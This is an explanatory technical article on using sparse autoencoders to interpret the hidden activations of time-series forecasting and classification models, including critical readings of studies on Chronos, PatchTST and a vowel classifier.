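# Sparse autoencoders for explaining the internal activations of time-series models

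## Time-series models, hidden activations and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger network as a short list of active features, which people then try to name. Researchers developed the method mostly on language models. Since 2025 they have also applied it to time-series models, which forecast, classify or fill gaps in measurements ordered in time, such as electricity load, intensive-care records and brain signals. Such a model can forecast well without anyone knowing which patterns in the series its forecasts depend on. An SAE is one way to look for those patterns inside the model.

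A forecasting model takes a window of past values, such as the last 336 hourly readings from an electricity meter, and outputs either a value for each hour ahead or a range of values with probabilities. A classifier outputs one score per class instead. Some series have several variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and models differ in whether they process these together. Many models are trained for a single dataset, while foundation models are pretrained on many datasets and then used on new series with little or no further training.

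Older forecasting methods were easier to inspect. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares today's networks with the vector autoregression, which economists have used for four decades. That model multiplies past values by fixed coefficients, so anyone can look up how much last month's interest rate counts towards this month's inflation forecast. A transformer, the architecture behind language models and most recent forecasters, computes new weights for every window, so it has no fixed coefficient to look up.

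### From a series to tokens

A transformer represents each token in a sequence as a vector and mixes information between positions through a mechanism called attention. A series of real numbers has no natural unit like the words or pieces of words in text, so designers have had to choose what counts as a token.

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) stays close to the language-model approach by turning each value into a token. It divides the values in a window by their average absolute value, then sorts the results into fixed bins between −15 and +15. The vocabulary of 4,096 tokens consists of 4,094 bins and two special markers, one for padding and missing values and one for the end of the series. In a window of 80, 100 and 120, the average is 100, so the values become 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Each bin is about 0.0073 wide, so two readings in this window that are less than about 0.7 apart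 can become the same token. Values beyond 15 times the average absolute value don't fit on the scale, which is a limitation for series with a steep trend.

Chronos then forecasts the way a language model generates text. It assigns a probability to every bin, samples one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Several such runs give a range of possible futures. The training loss ignores how far the predicted bin is from the correct one, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are adjacent.

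*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen et al., 2022) introduces PatchTST, a model that divides a time series into patches, short segments that each become one token. Each patch covers 16 consecutive steps and a new patch starts every 8 steps, so neighbours share half their values. A window of 336 steps gives 42 tokens, and a window of 512 gives the 64 in the title. A learned matrix turns the 16 numbers in a patch into a longer vector, and the model adds a second vector marking the patch's position. PatchTST processes each variable separately with the same network, and a final linear layer maps the token vectors to the forecast. On a dataset of 862 road-traffic series, patching lowered the squared error from 0.397 to 0.367 and cut training time from 10,040 seconds to 464.

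This choice matters for explaining the model. A Chronos token represents one rounded value, so information about any pattern longer than one step has to come from other positions through attention. A patch already contains some shape, such as a slope or a spike, before the first attention layer. *Zeus* (2026) describes patches as the dominant choice in time-series foundation models, and the Chronos family has switched to them too. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) presents a version with 120 million parameters that uses non-overlapping patches, takes in several variables along with outside information such as planned holidays, and outputs quantiles of the forecast directly. Results on the original Chronos therefore concern a way of making tokens that its successor no longer uses.

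### Hidden activations

The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers to produce a forecast. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden activation, for each position. In the largest version of Chronos, each vector has 1,024 entries, so a window of 512 values produces more than half a million numbers in each of the 24 encoder layers.

Some of what these activations encode is easy to read out. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) generated artificial series, some straight lines and some sine waves, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations at each layer and position. In MOMENT, a foundation model that works on patches, some layers separated the two kinds clearly and others did not. A probe can find only properties the researcher chose to test for, and finding a property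 doesn't show whether the model uses it.

### Explanations from the input, and two kinds of black box

Most explanations of time-series models describe only the input, using a saliency map that scores each time step of each variable. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) compares several ways of making these maps for networks that predict how long an engine will keep running. Occlusion sets three consecutive readings of one sensor to zero and scores them by how far the prediction drops. Integrated gradients moves from an all-zero window to the real one in 24 steps and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each reading along the way. The study then tests the maps by deletion, zeroing the 5, 10, 20 or 40% of readings with the highest scores. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change quickly as more readings are removed.

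A map that passes this test is useful because it shows where the evidence lies, and occlusion only requires being able to run the model. But the map doesn't name the pattern. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heartbeat on an electrocardiogram. A cardiologist reads a sequence of waves, each with a clinical meaning, while a saliency map might mark sample 137 as important. In one of the paper's recordings, two samples have the same height but belong to different waves, so their values alone don't show which wave each belongs to. *GRAIL* also points out that the scores depend on what replaces a deleted stretch. A flat line, noise and a plausible alternative heartbeat can each give a different map, and a sensor reading of zero may not have appeared in the training data.

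*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) goes further and argues that such flat scores cannot faithfully explain a time-series model's overall behaviour. That conclusion depends on the paper's own criterion of faithfulness, which readers may not accept. It seems hard to dispute, though, that the scores can leave unclear which pattern the model is using. Suppose a map highlights 6 p.m. on every day of an electricity series. The model might be using the daily cycle, the height of the evening peak, or the sudden jump just before it, and the map would look much the same in each case. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, turn to hidden activations for this reason, because scores on the input do not show the features that the forecaster has learned.

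Menadjiev and colleagues solve the naming problem by scoring whole waves, but they use waves already defined in cardiology, whereas an SAE is meant to learn its units from the network's activations.

That requires access to the network, and here the phrase "black box" causes some confusion. People use it for a model whose weights anyone can download but nobody understands. They also use it for a model that outsiders can only query, by sending in a series and getting back a forecast. Among the foundation models that Chen and Wang list, Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai, Lag-Llama and Time-MoE have open weights. TimeGPT is closed, and its developers have not disclosed even how it makes tokens. An SAE trained on activations can help with an open model that is hard to understand. For a query-only model it is useless, because there are no activations to collect. (TimeSAE, a method that trains the autoencoder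 on the input series, is an attempt to get around this.)

### Superposition

Single neurons, which are individual entries of the activation vector, are mostly hard to interpret in language models because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this happens because a network can store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

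*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller case, in which a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two on/off features. A positive $h$ means that $f_1$ is on, and a negative $h$ means that $f_2$ is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens on one input in 400. Storing only $f_1$ would cause an error on one input in 20. Sharing the dimension therefore causes fewer errors, provided that the features are rare and the readout is nonlinear. A linear readout of $h$ recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are.

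If activations work like this, methods such as principal component analysis cannot find all the features, because they return at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions. The SAE's dictionary therefore has to be overcomplete, with more features than dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary can reproduce the same vector in infinitely many ways, and requiring that only a few features be active at once narrows the choice.

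It is uncertain how far this carries over to forecasting models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what their toy results implied for real networks. Time series raise a further doubt, because the argument depends on features being rare. Few sentences mention the Byzantine Empire, but nearly every hourly electricity series has a daily cycle. Superposition offers little benefit for a property that is almost always present, and an autoencoder that allows only a few active features has to use one of them for that property on nearly every input.

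### The equations

Let $h$ be a hidden activation with $m$ entries, and let the dictionary have $n$ features, with $n$ larger than $m$. The encoder and the decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes one score per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets many of the scores to zero. What remains is $z$, the strengths of the active features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies every direction by its strength and adds up the results (plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$) to get $\hat{h}$, a copy of the activation. In the original recipe, training adjusts the weights to make

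$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

as small as possible. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sum of the strengths, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. The time-series model stays frozen throughout.

A small example has four features and an activation of three numbers. Suppose the encoder's scores are (0.9, 0.1, 2.0, 0.4) and the rule is to keep the two largest. That leaves 0.9 for feature 1 and 2.0 for feature 3. Let feature 1 have the direction (1, 0, 0) and feature 3 the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), and let the constant vector be zero. The copy is then

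$$0.9 \times (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.9,\ 1.2,\ 1.6).$$

If the true activation was (1.0, 1.2, 1.5), the differences are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the squared error is 0.02.

### Ways of keeping the code sparse

The main variants of the SAE differ in how they turn scores into strengths.

The L1 version uses the loss above and lets $\sigma$ be the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this version to try to take features out of superposition. Without the penalty, nothing in training pushes features to zero. But the penalty also makes active features come out too weak, a side effect called shrinkage. For a single feature with a direction of length one and a true strength $a$, the strength that minimizes $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $z = a - \lambda/2$, so every active feature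 in this simple setting comes out too weak by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 2.0 comes out at 1.9.

The gated version of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, was designed to remove shrinkage. It computes two things for each feature, a gate $g$ and a magnitude $m$, and combines them as

$$z = \mathbf{1}[g(h) > 0] \odot m(h).$$

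A feature takes its magnitude when its gate is positive and is zero otherwise. The penalty applies only to the gates, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes. On language models, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features to reconstruct activations comparably well. But Shi and colleagues note that people who rated the features without knowing which method had produced them did not find them easier to interpret. Accurate magnitudes may matter more for time series than for text, because a researcher may want to check whether a feature's strength rises with the steepness of a slope.

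TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest scores, as in the example with $k = 2$. A researcher who wants about 64 active features can set $k = 64$ directly, instead of trying values of $\lambda$ until L1 gives about that many. The drawback is that a flat line and a turbulent stretch get the same number of features. A variant called BatchTopK lets the number vary by fixing only its average over a batch of activations.

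JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 for all four features would leave three active, with scores of 0.9, 2.0 and 0.4. Whether a feature is active doesn't depend on the other features' scores, so the number of active features can vary from one activation to the next. Training penalizes this number, but because it changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient and training uses an approximate one.

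Any of these can have dead features, which never or almost never become active. An inactive feature contributes nothing to the copy, so training barely corrects it and it tends to stay dead. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of the features in very wide dictionaries for language models were dead when researchers did nothing to prevent it. An additional loss term, which trains the dead features to reproduce what the live ones miss, kept the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features. A dictionary's size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of its features are alive.

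### From training to a named feature

To train an SAE on a time-series model, researchers usually run many series through the frozen model, save the activations at one layer and train the SAE on them. In *Dissecting Chronos*, for example, Mishra (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Chronos activations and kept 64 features active at a time.

The next step is to name the features, each of which is so far only a direction with a strength. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature from a concept, which is a property that people can describe in words. To match a feature to a concept, researchers look at the inputs on which the feature is strongest. For text, a language model can compare passages with high and low values of the feature and propose a description, and researchers then check how well the description predicts the feature on other passages.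 Plots of time series are harder to put into words, so researchers often generate artificial series with a known trend, cycle or jump and calculate which of these properties each feature correlates with.

These correlations can be misleading. With thousands of features and a dozen properties, a few high values will turn up by chance. The properties also overlap. A rising trend and an upward jump both make a window end higher than it begins, so a feature that responds to one may be named after the other. The strongest examples show only the top of a feature's range, and examples that activate it more weakly, which are usually far more common, may look quite different. Researchers also disagree about whether a second training run would find the same features.

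The last step is to intervene, which gives stronger evidence than correlation because it shows whether the output depends on the feature. Ablation sets a feature to zero and measures how the output changes. Steering changes the output in a chosen way by raising or lowering a feature, or by adding a vector to the activation. Wiliński and colleagues steered a model without an SAE. To make its forecasts periodic, they subtracted the typical activations for straight lines from those for sine waves and added a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference $S$ to the model's activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha S$.

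### What removing a feature measures

To ablate a feature, the researcher encodes the activation, sets the feature's strength to zero, decodes, and runs the rest of the model on the result. In a TopK autoencoder, the researcher has to set the strength to zero after the selection, because otherwise the feature with the next-largest score would be selected in its place. This procedure removes the feature, but it also replaces the true activation with an imperfect copy.

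Suppose the untouched model has a forecast error of 1.00. The error rises to 1.30 when the full reconstruction is swapped in, and to 1.32 when one feature is also removed. Removing the feature therefore adds 0.02, while the swap adds 0.30 whichever feature the researcher picks. Comparing the final error with that of the untouched model would wrongly attribute all 0.32 to the feature. Under that comparison, removing a feature that does nothing would seem to increase the error by 0.30, and removing one that lowers the error from 1.30 to 1.25 would seem to increase it by 0.25. This mistake alone could produce a finding that every feature matters. Mishra's ablation formula subtracts a score labelled "original", so its results depend on whether that label refers to the untouched model or the model with the full reconstruction.

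Liu and Xie define the effect of feature $i$ against the reconstruction:

$$\text{effect}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(\hat{h}^{(-i)}),\, y\big) - \ell\big(f(\hat{h}),\, y\big)\right].$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the model, $\hat{h}^{(-i)}$ is the copy without feature $i$, $y$ is the actual value and $\ell$ is the forecast error. They also run a control that keeps the original activation and subtracts only the feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is its direction. The right baseline for this control is the unmodified model, because whatever the SAE failed to copy is present in both runs. In the small example, removing feature 3 from the copy leaves (0.9, 0, 0), while subtracting it from the true activation leaves (1.0, 0, −0.1), and the difference is exactly the reconstruction error. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the two experiments may give different estimates of how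 much a feature matters. A large gap between them suggests that the forecast depends on something the dictionary has missed.

The same holds for steering. If the researcher changes a feature's strength and decodes the result, the baseline is the forecast from the unchanged reconstruction. If the researcher instead adds a direction to the original activation, the baseline is the unmodified model's forecast.

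## Two small transformers: a vowel classifier and a one-layer forecaster

Activation patching is another way to intervene in a model without an SAE. Researchers copy part of a hidden activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another and see how the output changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) tried both activation patching and an SAE on the same small classifier.

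The classifier identifies which of nine men is speaking from the way he says two Japanese vowels. Its dataset, JapaneseVowels, has 270 series for training and 370 for testing, each with 12 variables that describe the sound in successive short frames. The original recordings last between 7 and 29 frames, but the version in this study cuts or pads them all to 25, according to Kalnare's (2025) *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks*, the bachelor's thesis that preceded the paper. Three convolutional layers combine each time step with its neighbours. Three transformer layers follow, each with eight attention heads (attention mechanisms that run in parallel), and a final layer gives each speaker a probability. The trained model classified 97.57% of the test series correctly, with nine mistakes.

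### Copying activations between two recordings

For their main experiment, Kalnāre and colleagues picked two test recordings of speaker 2. The model recognized one of them with a probability of 100%. It gave the right speaker only 10.72% on the other and chose speaker 3 instead. They ran the model on the first recording and saved the outputs of its attention heads. Then they ran it on the misclassified recording, replaced the outputs of some heads with the saved ones, and let the rest of the computation continue. Their measure is the change in the probability of the true speaker:

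$$\Delta P = P_{\text{patched}}(y_{\text{true}}) - P_{\text{orig}}(y_{\text{true}}).$$

Replacing all eight heads in the first layer gave 0.89. The paper describes this number both as the rise in probability and as the probability that the patch recovers. It is more likely the rise, because that fits the definition of $\Delta P$ and the thesis describes the same bars as changes in confidence. In a second pair of recordings, the probability went from 0.185 to 0.855, and the chart labels that bar 0.67, the difference. On this reading, the final probability for the first pair was about 0.997. If 0.89 were instead the final probability, the rise would be 0.78, so the patch restored most of the missing probability either way.

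Kalnāre and colleagues patched only from the good run into the bad one. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, this tests whether the copied part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. The experiment therefore didn't show that the model needs its first-layer heads to recognize speaker 2.

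Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between inputs that differ in one respect, such as two sentences that name different landmarks, because patching detects whatever differs between the two runs. Two recordings of the same man can differ at every time step and in every variable. A useful control would be to patch in activations from another speaker, such as speaker 7. If the model then classified the recording as speaker 7, the patch would be carrying over the donor recording's class rather than repairing a faulty step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends controls of this kind, with activations from unrelated runs, but Kalnāre and colleagues report none.

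Within the first layer, head 6 had the largest effect on its own, raising the probability to 0.787. The paper takes this as a sign of a sparse circuit, in which a few heads produce most of the effect. The second pair, from speaker 3, doesn't support that very well, because the best single head, head 3, added only 0.19. Heads 0 and 5, which the paper counts among the five strongest in the first pair, made the second one worse. Patching the whole first layer had the largest effect in both pairs, so that result looks more reliable, although two pairs are very few.

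Kalnāre and colleagues also patched head 6 one time step at a time. The separate rises in probability added up to 0.43, against 0.68 for the whole head, and they attribute the gap to time steps reinforcing one another. But some gap would appear even without reinforcement, because probability does not rise linearly with the model's raw score. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same change in raw score can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Suppose ten time steps contributed equally and independently to the log-odds of the right speaker, and together took the probability from 0.107 to 0.787. Each alone would raise it by less than 0.04, so the ten separate rises would total about 0.37, well short of 0.68, without any interaction between time steps.

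### Motifs in the classifier's sparse features

Kalnāre and colleagues used an L1 penalty to train the SAE on a different part of the network, the output of the feed-forward block in the first transformer layer. This block processes each position separately after attention. Their plots show about 120 features, and Kalnāre's thesis describes the code as low-dimensional, so the dictionary was probably not overcomplete.

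The clearest motif belongs to feature 15 at time step 22. The test series that activated it most all came from speaker 8 and had a peak in variables 2, 5 and 9 together with a dip in variable 7. The features also suggest a reason for the mistake in the first pair of recordings. Features 78 and 85 were active in the correctly classified recording. In the misclassified one, feature 41 was broadly active instead, and it is often active for speaker 3, whom the model wrongly predicted.

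This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few selected plots. The paper doesn't report how many of speaker 8's recordings lack the motif, or how many recordings of other speakers have it. Such counts would help because a list in the thesis shows feature 5 standing out for speaker 9 at step 23, speaker 8 at step 22 and speaker 7 at step 21, so the feature can't be matched to a single speaker. Padding could be part of the reason. If the padding comes at the end, a recording of 15 frames contains only padding at step 22, and features at late steps might partly reflect how long each man spoke.

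Kalnāre and colleagues also did not test any SAE feature by intervention. They suggest steering a feature and measuring $\Delta P$, but the thesis leaves this experiment out of scope. It gives a strength of 5 as an example, nearly eight times the 0.635 that feature 15 reached in its top recording, and a change that large could disturb the output for reasons unrelated to the motif. The strong causal evidence in this study is about attention heads, which nobody has matched to a pattern in the sound. The evidence for the features with recognizable patterns is only correlational.

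### Linear forecasters and the doubt about superposition

The other small transformer is a forecaster, studied to find out whether it uses superposition at all. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) starts from the long-standing finding that very simple models do about as well as transformer forecasters on the standard benchmarks. The usual example is DLinear, from 2023. It smooths the input window with a moving average to get a trend, treats the remainder as a second series, forecasts each with one linear layer and adds the results. Every forecast value is therefore a weighted sum of past values. For example, the forecast for tomorrow's electricity load at 9 a.m. might depend mostly on the load at 9 a.m. today and a week ago.

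*FreqLite* (2026) repeats an explanation from earlier work that a single linear map can capture periodic patterns, and that two further choices make it robust: normalizing each window and undoing this in the forecast, and treating each variable separately. PatchTST also does both.

Whether the linear models outperform transformers depends on the transformer. On a temperature-forecasting task, *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025) found that they clearly beat a standard transformer and two early forecasting transformers, Informer and Autoformer. But *PENGUIN* (2025) reports state-of-the-art forecasts from a newer transformer whose attention is built around periodic patterns.

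Yıldırım's proposed explanation is that the benchmarks contain too few features for superposition to be useful. To test this, Yıldırım trained PatchTST with a single transformer layer on eight datasets: weather, electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates and four sets of readings from power transformers (the ETT datasets). Forecasting 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead on each dataset gives 32 settings. The models are narrow, with token vectors of 16 to 128 entries. The feed-forward block doubles this width, applies a smooth variant of ReLU and narrows the result back to the original width.

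The SAEs take the widened activations as input. Their dictionaries have 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as the block has entries, which gives 16, 32 or 128 features in the ETT models. Yıldırım focused on the forecasts rather than on naming features, partly because SAEs can produce interpretable-looking features even from untrained networks.

### Three predictions

Enlarging the SAE's dictionary hardly improved the forecast when the SAE's copy replaced the true activation. A larger dictionary should help if the block stores many features in overlapping directions, because a small one has to leave some of them out. With the smallest dictionary, the forecast error was between 1% lower and 3.3% higher than with the original activations. The average absolute difference between the largest and smallest dictionaries was 0.214 percentage points, and almost half of it comes from the traffic data.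 On both traffic and electricity, the larger dictionary did better at all four horizons.

The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately in every case, cutting the error by almost half in one ETT setting. Yıldırım concludes that the extra features describe something real in the activations that the forecasts don't depend on.

Dead features were supposed to provide a second test for superposition. If the model uses superposition, a larger dictionary should gain mostly live features, whereas otherwise many of the added features should be dead. In the largest dictionaries, the share of dead features was between zero and 7% in 29 of the 32 settings. It exceeded half in the other three, all on traffic, and reached 65.8%. The paper's conclusion that overcomplete dictionaries "remain largely inactive" doesn't match these numbers. Elsewhere Yıldırım acknowledges that most of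 the features are active and argues that activity alone proves little. That is reasonable, especially since a feature counts as alive if it activates above 0.00001 just once in the test set. But if live features aren't treated as evidence for superposition, dead ones can't be treated as evidence against it. Dead features are also a common training problem in language models, where researchers generally think superposition is widespread.

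The remaining prediction was that amplifying the SAE's features should noticeably change the forecast if those features matter. To test this, Yıldırım multiplied the strengths of the ten most active features in each large dictionary by five. The forecast changed by 0.031 on average and by 0.061 at most, in units of each variable's standard deviation. The largest change was on electricity at 336 steps, where it was nearly a quarter of the model's mean absolute error of 0.262. On one of the ETT datasets, the change was only 4% of the model's error. The experiment had no control with randomly chosen features or directions to compare these changes against.

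Small effects don't clearly count against superposition. If a block of 32 entries held only a few features, each with its own dimension, changing one feature should change the forecast a lot. Small effects could come from a block with many overlapping features, or from one that contributes little to the forecast.

### How much the layer matters

Yıldırım checked this last possibility by setting all the widened activations to zero, which removes the feed-forward block and leaves attention in place. By the paper's table, the error rose in 29 of the 32 settings, with a median increase of 5.8%; the text gives 28 settings and 6.8%. The increases vary widely, as a selection from Yıldırım's results shows. All percentages are changes in squared error from the untouched model.

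| Dataset and horizon | Block set to zero | Smallest dictionary | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | +131.4% | +3.28% | +2.89% |
| Traffic, 336 | +12.3% | +2.99% | +1.23% |
| Traffic, 720 | +5.0% | +1.78% | +1.10% |
| Weather, 336 | +7.0% | −0.03% | −0.08% |
| ETTh1, 720 | +1.4% | −0.28% | −0.24% |
| ETTm2, 720 | +0.2% | −1.00% | −0.74% |

Half of the 32 settings use ETT data, where removing the whole block produces a median increase of only about 1.75%. With an effect that small, no dictionary can make much difference to the forecast, whether or not the block uses superposition, so a flat result in those 16 settings is close to uninformative.

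Where the block does matter, dictionary size sometimes affects the results. On traffic at 336 steps, the smallest dictionary loses about a quarter of the block's contribution and the largest loses a tenth. The paper reports this difference as a share of the total forecast error, which makes it less than 2 percentage points. Electricity at 96 steps is the best evidence for Yıldırım's view, because removing the block more than doubles the error, yet the smallest dictionary preserves almost all of the block's contribution.

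Even the electricity figure may make the block look more important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer replacing activations with their average to replacing them with zero, because zero is an arbitrary value that can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. In Yıldırım's smallest dictionary for traffic at 336 steps, only 0.3 features are active per patch on average, so at least about two-thirds of patches have none. For those patches the SAE's copy is the same constant vector, assuming that the decoder has the usual constant term. Yet replacing the activations with the SAE's copies raises the error by only 3%, compared with 12.3% for zeros. Much of the damage from zeroing therefore seems to come from removing a fixed offset that the rest of the model was trained with, and less of it from losing information about the series.

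These SAEs are also extremely sparse. At the main penalty setting, they use between 0.3 and about 10 features per patch, whereas Liu and Xie's larger PatchTST dictionaries had roughly 190 to 310 active features and mostly few dead ones. When Yıldırım retrained the SAEs with weaker penalties, the number of active features rose smoothly, reaching 176 for the large electricity dictionary. The paper reports only feature counts for these runs, not forecast errors, so it is unclear whether a less sparse dictionary would benefit more from being larger.

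### From a flat result to "not necessary"

The title's claim needs only one example: a model that forecasts competitively and doesn't use superposition. Both halves are open to question.

The single-layer model forecasts weather and electricity about as well as the published three-layer PatchTST. Across the seven datasets they share, its squared error is about 3.5% higher on average, and 16% higher in one ETT setting. Yıldırım puts the gap at about 2% and finds it unlikely that superposition would contribute nothing to "the first 98% of performance" and appear only at the end. But a 2% higher error doesn't mean that a model has 98% of the performance. If a linear model is also only a few percent behind, the transformer adds only those few percent, and that is where one would look for anything only a transformer can do.

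Yıldırım didn't run DLinear, so the paper doesn't show how large that margin is. For exchange rates, *Neural CDEs as Correctors for Learned Time Series Models* (2025) lists DLinear errors of 0.085, 0.162, 0.333 and 0.896 at the four horizons. Yıldırım's transformer has higher errors of 0.096, 0.191, 0.372 and 0.978. Differences between the two set-ups may affect these numbers, but the transformer doesn't seem to improve on DLinear on this dataset.

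The evidence that the model lacks superposition comes from the widened activations, where superposition is least likely. They have twice as many dimensions as the token vectors, so features have less need to share them. Yıldırım acknowledges this and calls the negative result informative for that reason, but this seems backwards. Finding superposition there would have suggested that the narrower parts of the network have it too, but not finding it is only weak evidence about token vectors with 16 entries. The architecture also makes the small gap between dictionary sizes less surprising. The block narrows its activations to half their width before passing them on, so even the smallest dictionary, at half width, has one feature for every dimension of the block's output. This doesn't guarantee a good copy, since the SAE isn't trained to find the directions that matter for that output.

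Yıldırım trained each configuration with one fixed random seed, so we can't tell how much a difference of 0.2 points would vary between runs. The share of dead features on the traffic data gives some reason to worry about chance variation. It is 0.3% in the model that forecasts 96 steps and 54.9% in the one that forecasts 192, although both use the same data.

The linear models support the title's claim better than the SAEs do. DLinear has no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features, so if it forecasts competitively, we can conclude without examining a transformer that competitive forecasting doesn't require superposition. The same argument applies to FITS, a linear model that works on the frequencies in a series. Yıldırım reports that FITS matches PatchTST while using 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. The SAEs could add evidence that a transformer trained on the same data also does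 without superposition, but the tests are too insensitive to settle this for most of the 32 settings.

Yıldırım claims less than the title suggests. He or she doesn't rule out superposition in other time-series transformers or in other parts of these models, and accepts that a different SAE or training method might find more. Yıldırım also suggests that medical and financial series could require richer features than the benchmarks do. The paper contrasts these small models, each trained on a single dataset, with the pretrained Chronos models, in which other researchers have reported interpretable features.

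## Chronos-T5: naming features and deleting them

In March 2026, Mishra trained SAEs on Chronos-T5-Large and presents this as the first application of SAEs to a time-series foundation model. Chronos-T5-Large is the largest version of Chronos, a forecaster that turns each value of a series into a token. It has 710 million parameters, and Ansari and colleagues trained it on 28 datasets with about 84 billion observations in total. By contrast, the PatchTST models in which Yıldırım looked for superposition had one layer and were each trained on one dataset.

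An encoder reads the whole window. A decoder then produces the forecast using only the last encoder layer's output activations and the forecast tokens it has already produced.

Mishra trained a TopK SAE with 64 active features at each of six layers. Each SAE has 8,192 features, eight times the width of the activation, for a total of 49,152. Mishra used an automatic procedure to name as many features as possible, then deleted 392 of them, one at a time, to see how much the forecasts worsened.

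### Labels from artificial series

The naming procedure runs artificial series with known trends, seasonality, level shifts (sudden, lasting jumps) and noise through the frozen model and the SAE to measure how strongly each feature activates on each series. A feature gets a label when its activity correlates with one of these properties. For example, a feature that is strong on series with a level shift and weak on the rest is labelled a change detector. Nobody has to look at plots, so going through almost 50,000 features is practical, but Mishra acknowledges that the labels are heuristic.

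Overall, 17.2% of the features got a label. The final encoder layer has the highest share, at 59.8%, while the other five layers average only 8.7% and the lowest has 3.1%. Mishra describes early encoder features as responding to low-level frequency, middle ones as detecting change, and final ones as a rich mixture of temporal concepts, which is the hierarchy the paper's title refers to.

The published tables suggest that the share of labelled features jumps to 59.8% because more features are active, rather than because the model's activations become more meaningful towards the end of the encoder. At three of the layers, 4.9, 25.8 and 59.8% of features have labels, while 4.8, 23.3 and 54.0% are active at all. A feature that never activates has no variation to correlate with anything, so it can't get a label. If almost every live feature does get one, the labelled share just measures how many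 features are live. This is an inference from three pairs of numbers, but the pairs agree closely in size as well as order. If it is right, features in the final layer are no easier to name than features elsewhere. That layer's SAE has fewer dead features, which may have as much to do with how its training went as with what the model represents.

Oddly, the labelled shares are slightly higher than the active ones, with a gap of about 475 features in the final encoder layer. This is probably because the two counts come from different inputs, and some features respond to the artificial series but not to the data used to count activity.

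Only about 390 of that dictionary's 8,192 features (4.8%) are active, far fewer than the 1,024 entries in the activation, so the dictionary is not overcomplete in practice. More varied data might activate some of the silent features, but more than 600 of them would need to activate to make it so.

If nearly every live feature gets a label, the labels may also be too easy to earn. Suppose there were 100 artificial series and the threshold were a correlation of 0.2. A feature unrelated to a property would pass about 5% of the time, and with four separate properties, it would match at least one about 19% of the time. A stricter threshold would reduce this. Shuffling the properties among the series and repeating the labelling would show how many features get a label by chance.

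Chance matches are probably less of a problem than labels that fit for the wrong reason. The correlation between a straight ramp and a jump halfway through the window is 0.87, so a feature that only tracks the series' current level would follow both. On a series with a level shift, this feature would rise at the jump and stay high, and correlation could easily mislabel it as a change detector. A real change detector would be active only around the jump. The difference matters a great deal for the deletion results, because a forecaster without information about the current level will forecast badly whether or not the series changes abruptly.

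### Scoring a range of possible futures

Chronos produces several sampled futures instead of one forecast, so the score has to judge a whole distribution. Mishra uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give two equivalent definitions:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

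Here $y$ is the observed value, $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $x$, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The expression on the right is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives only one value has no spread to subtract, so its score is the absolute error.

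Because of the subtraction, forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating a distribution other than the one they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel call a scoring rule with this property proper. Without the subtraction, a forecaster would do best by naming one central value and hiding any uncertainty.

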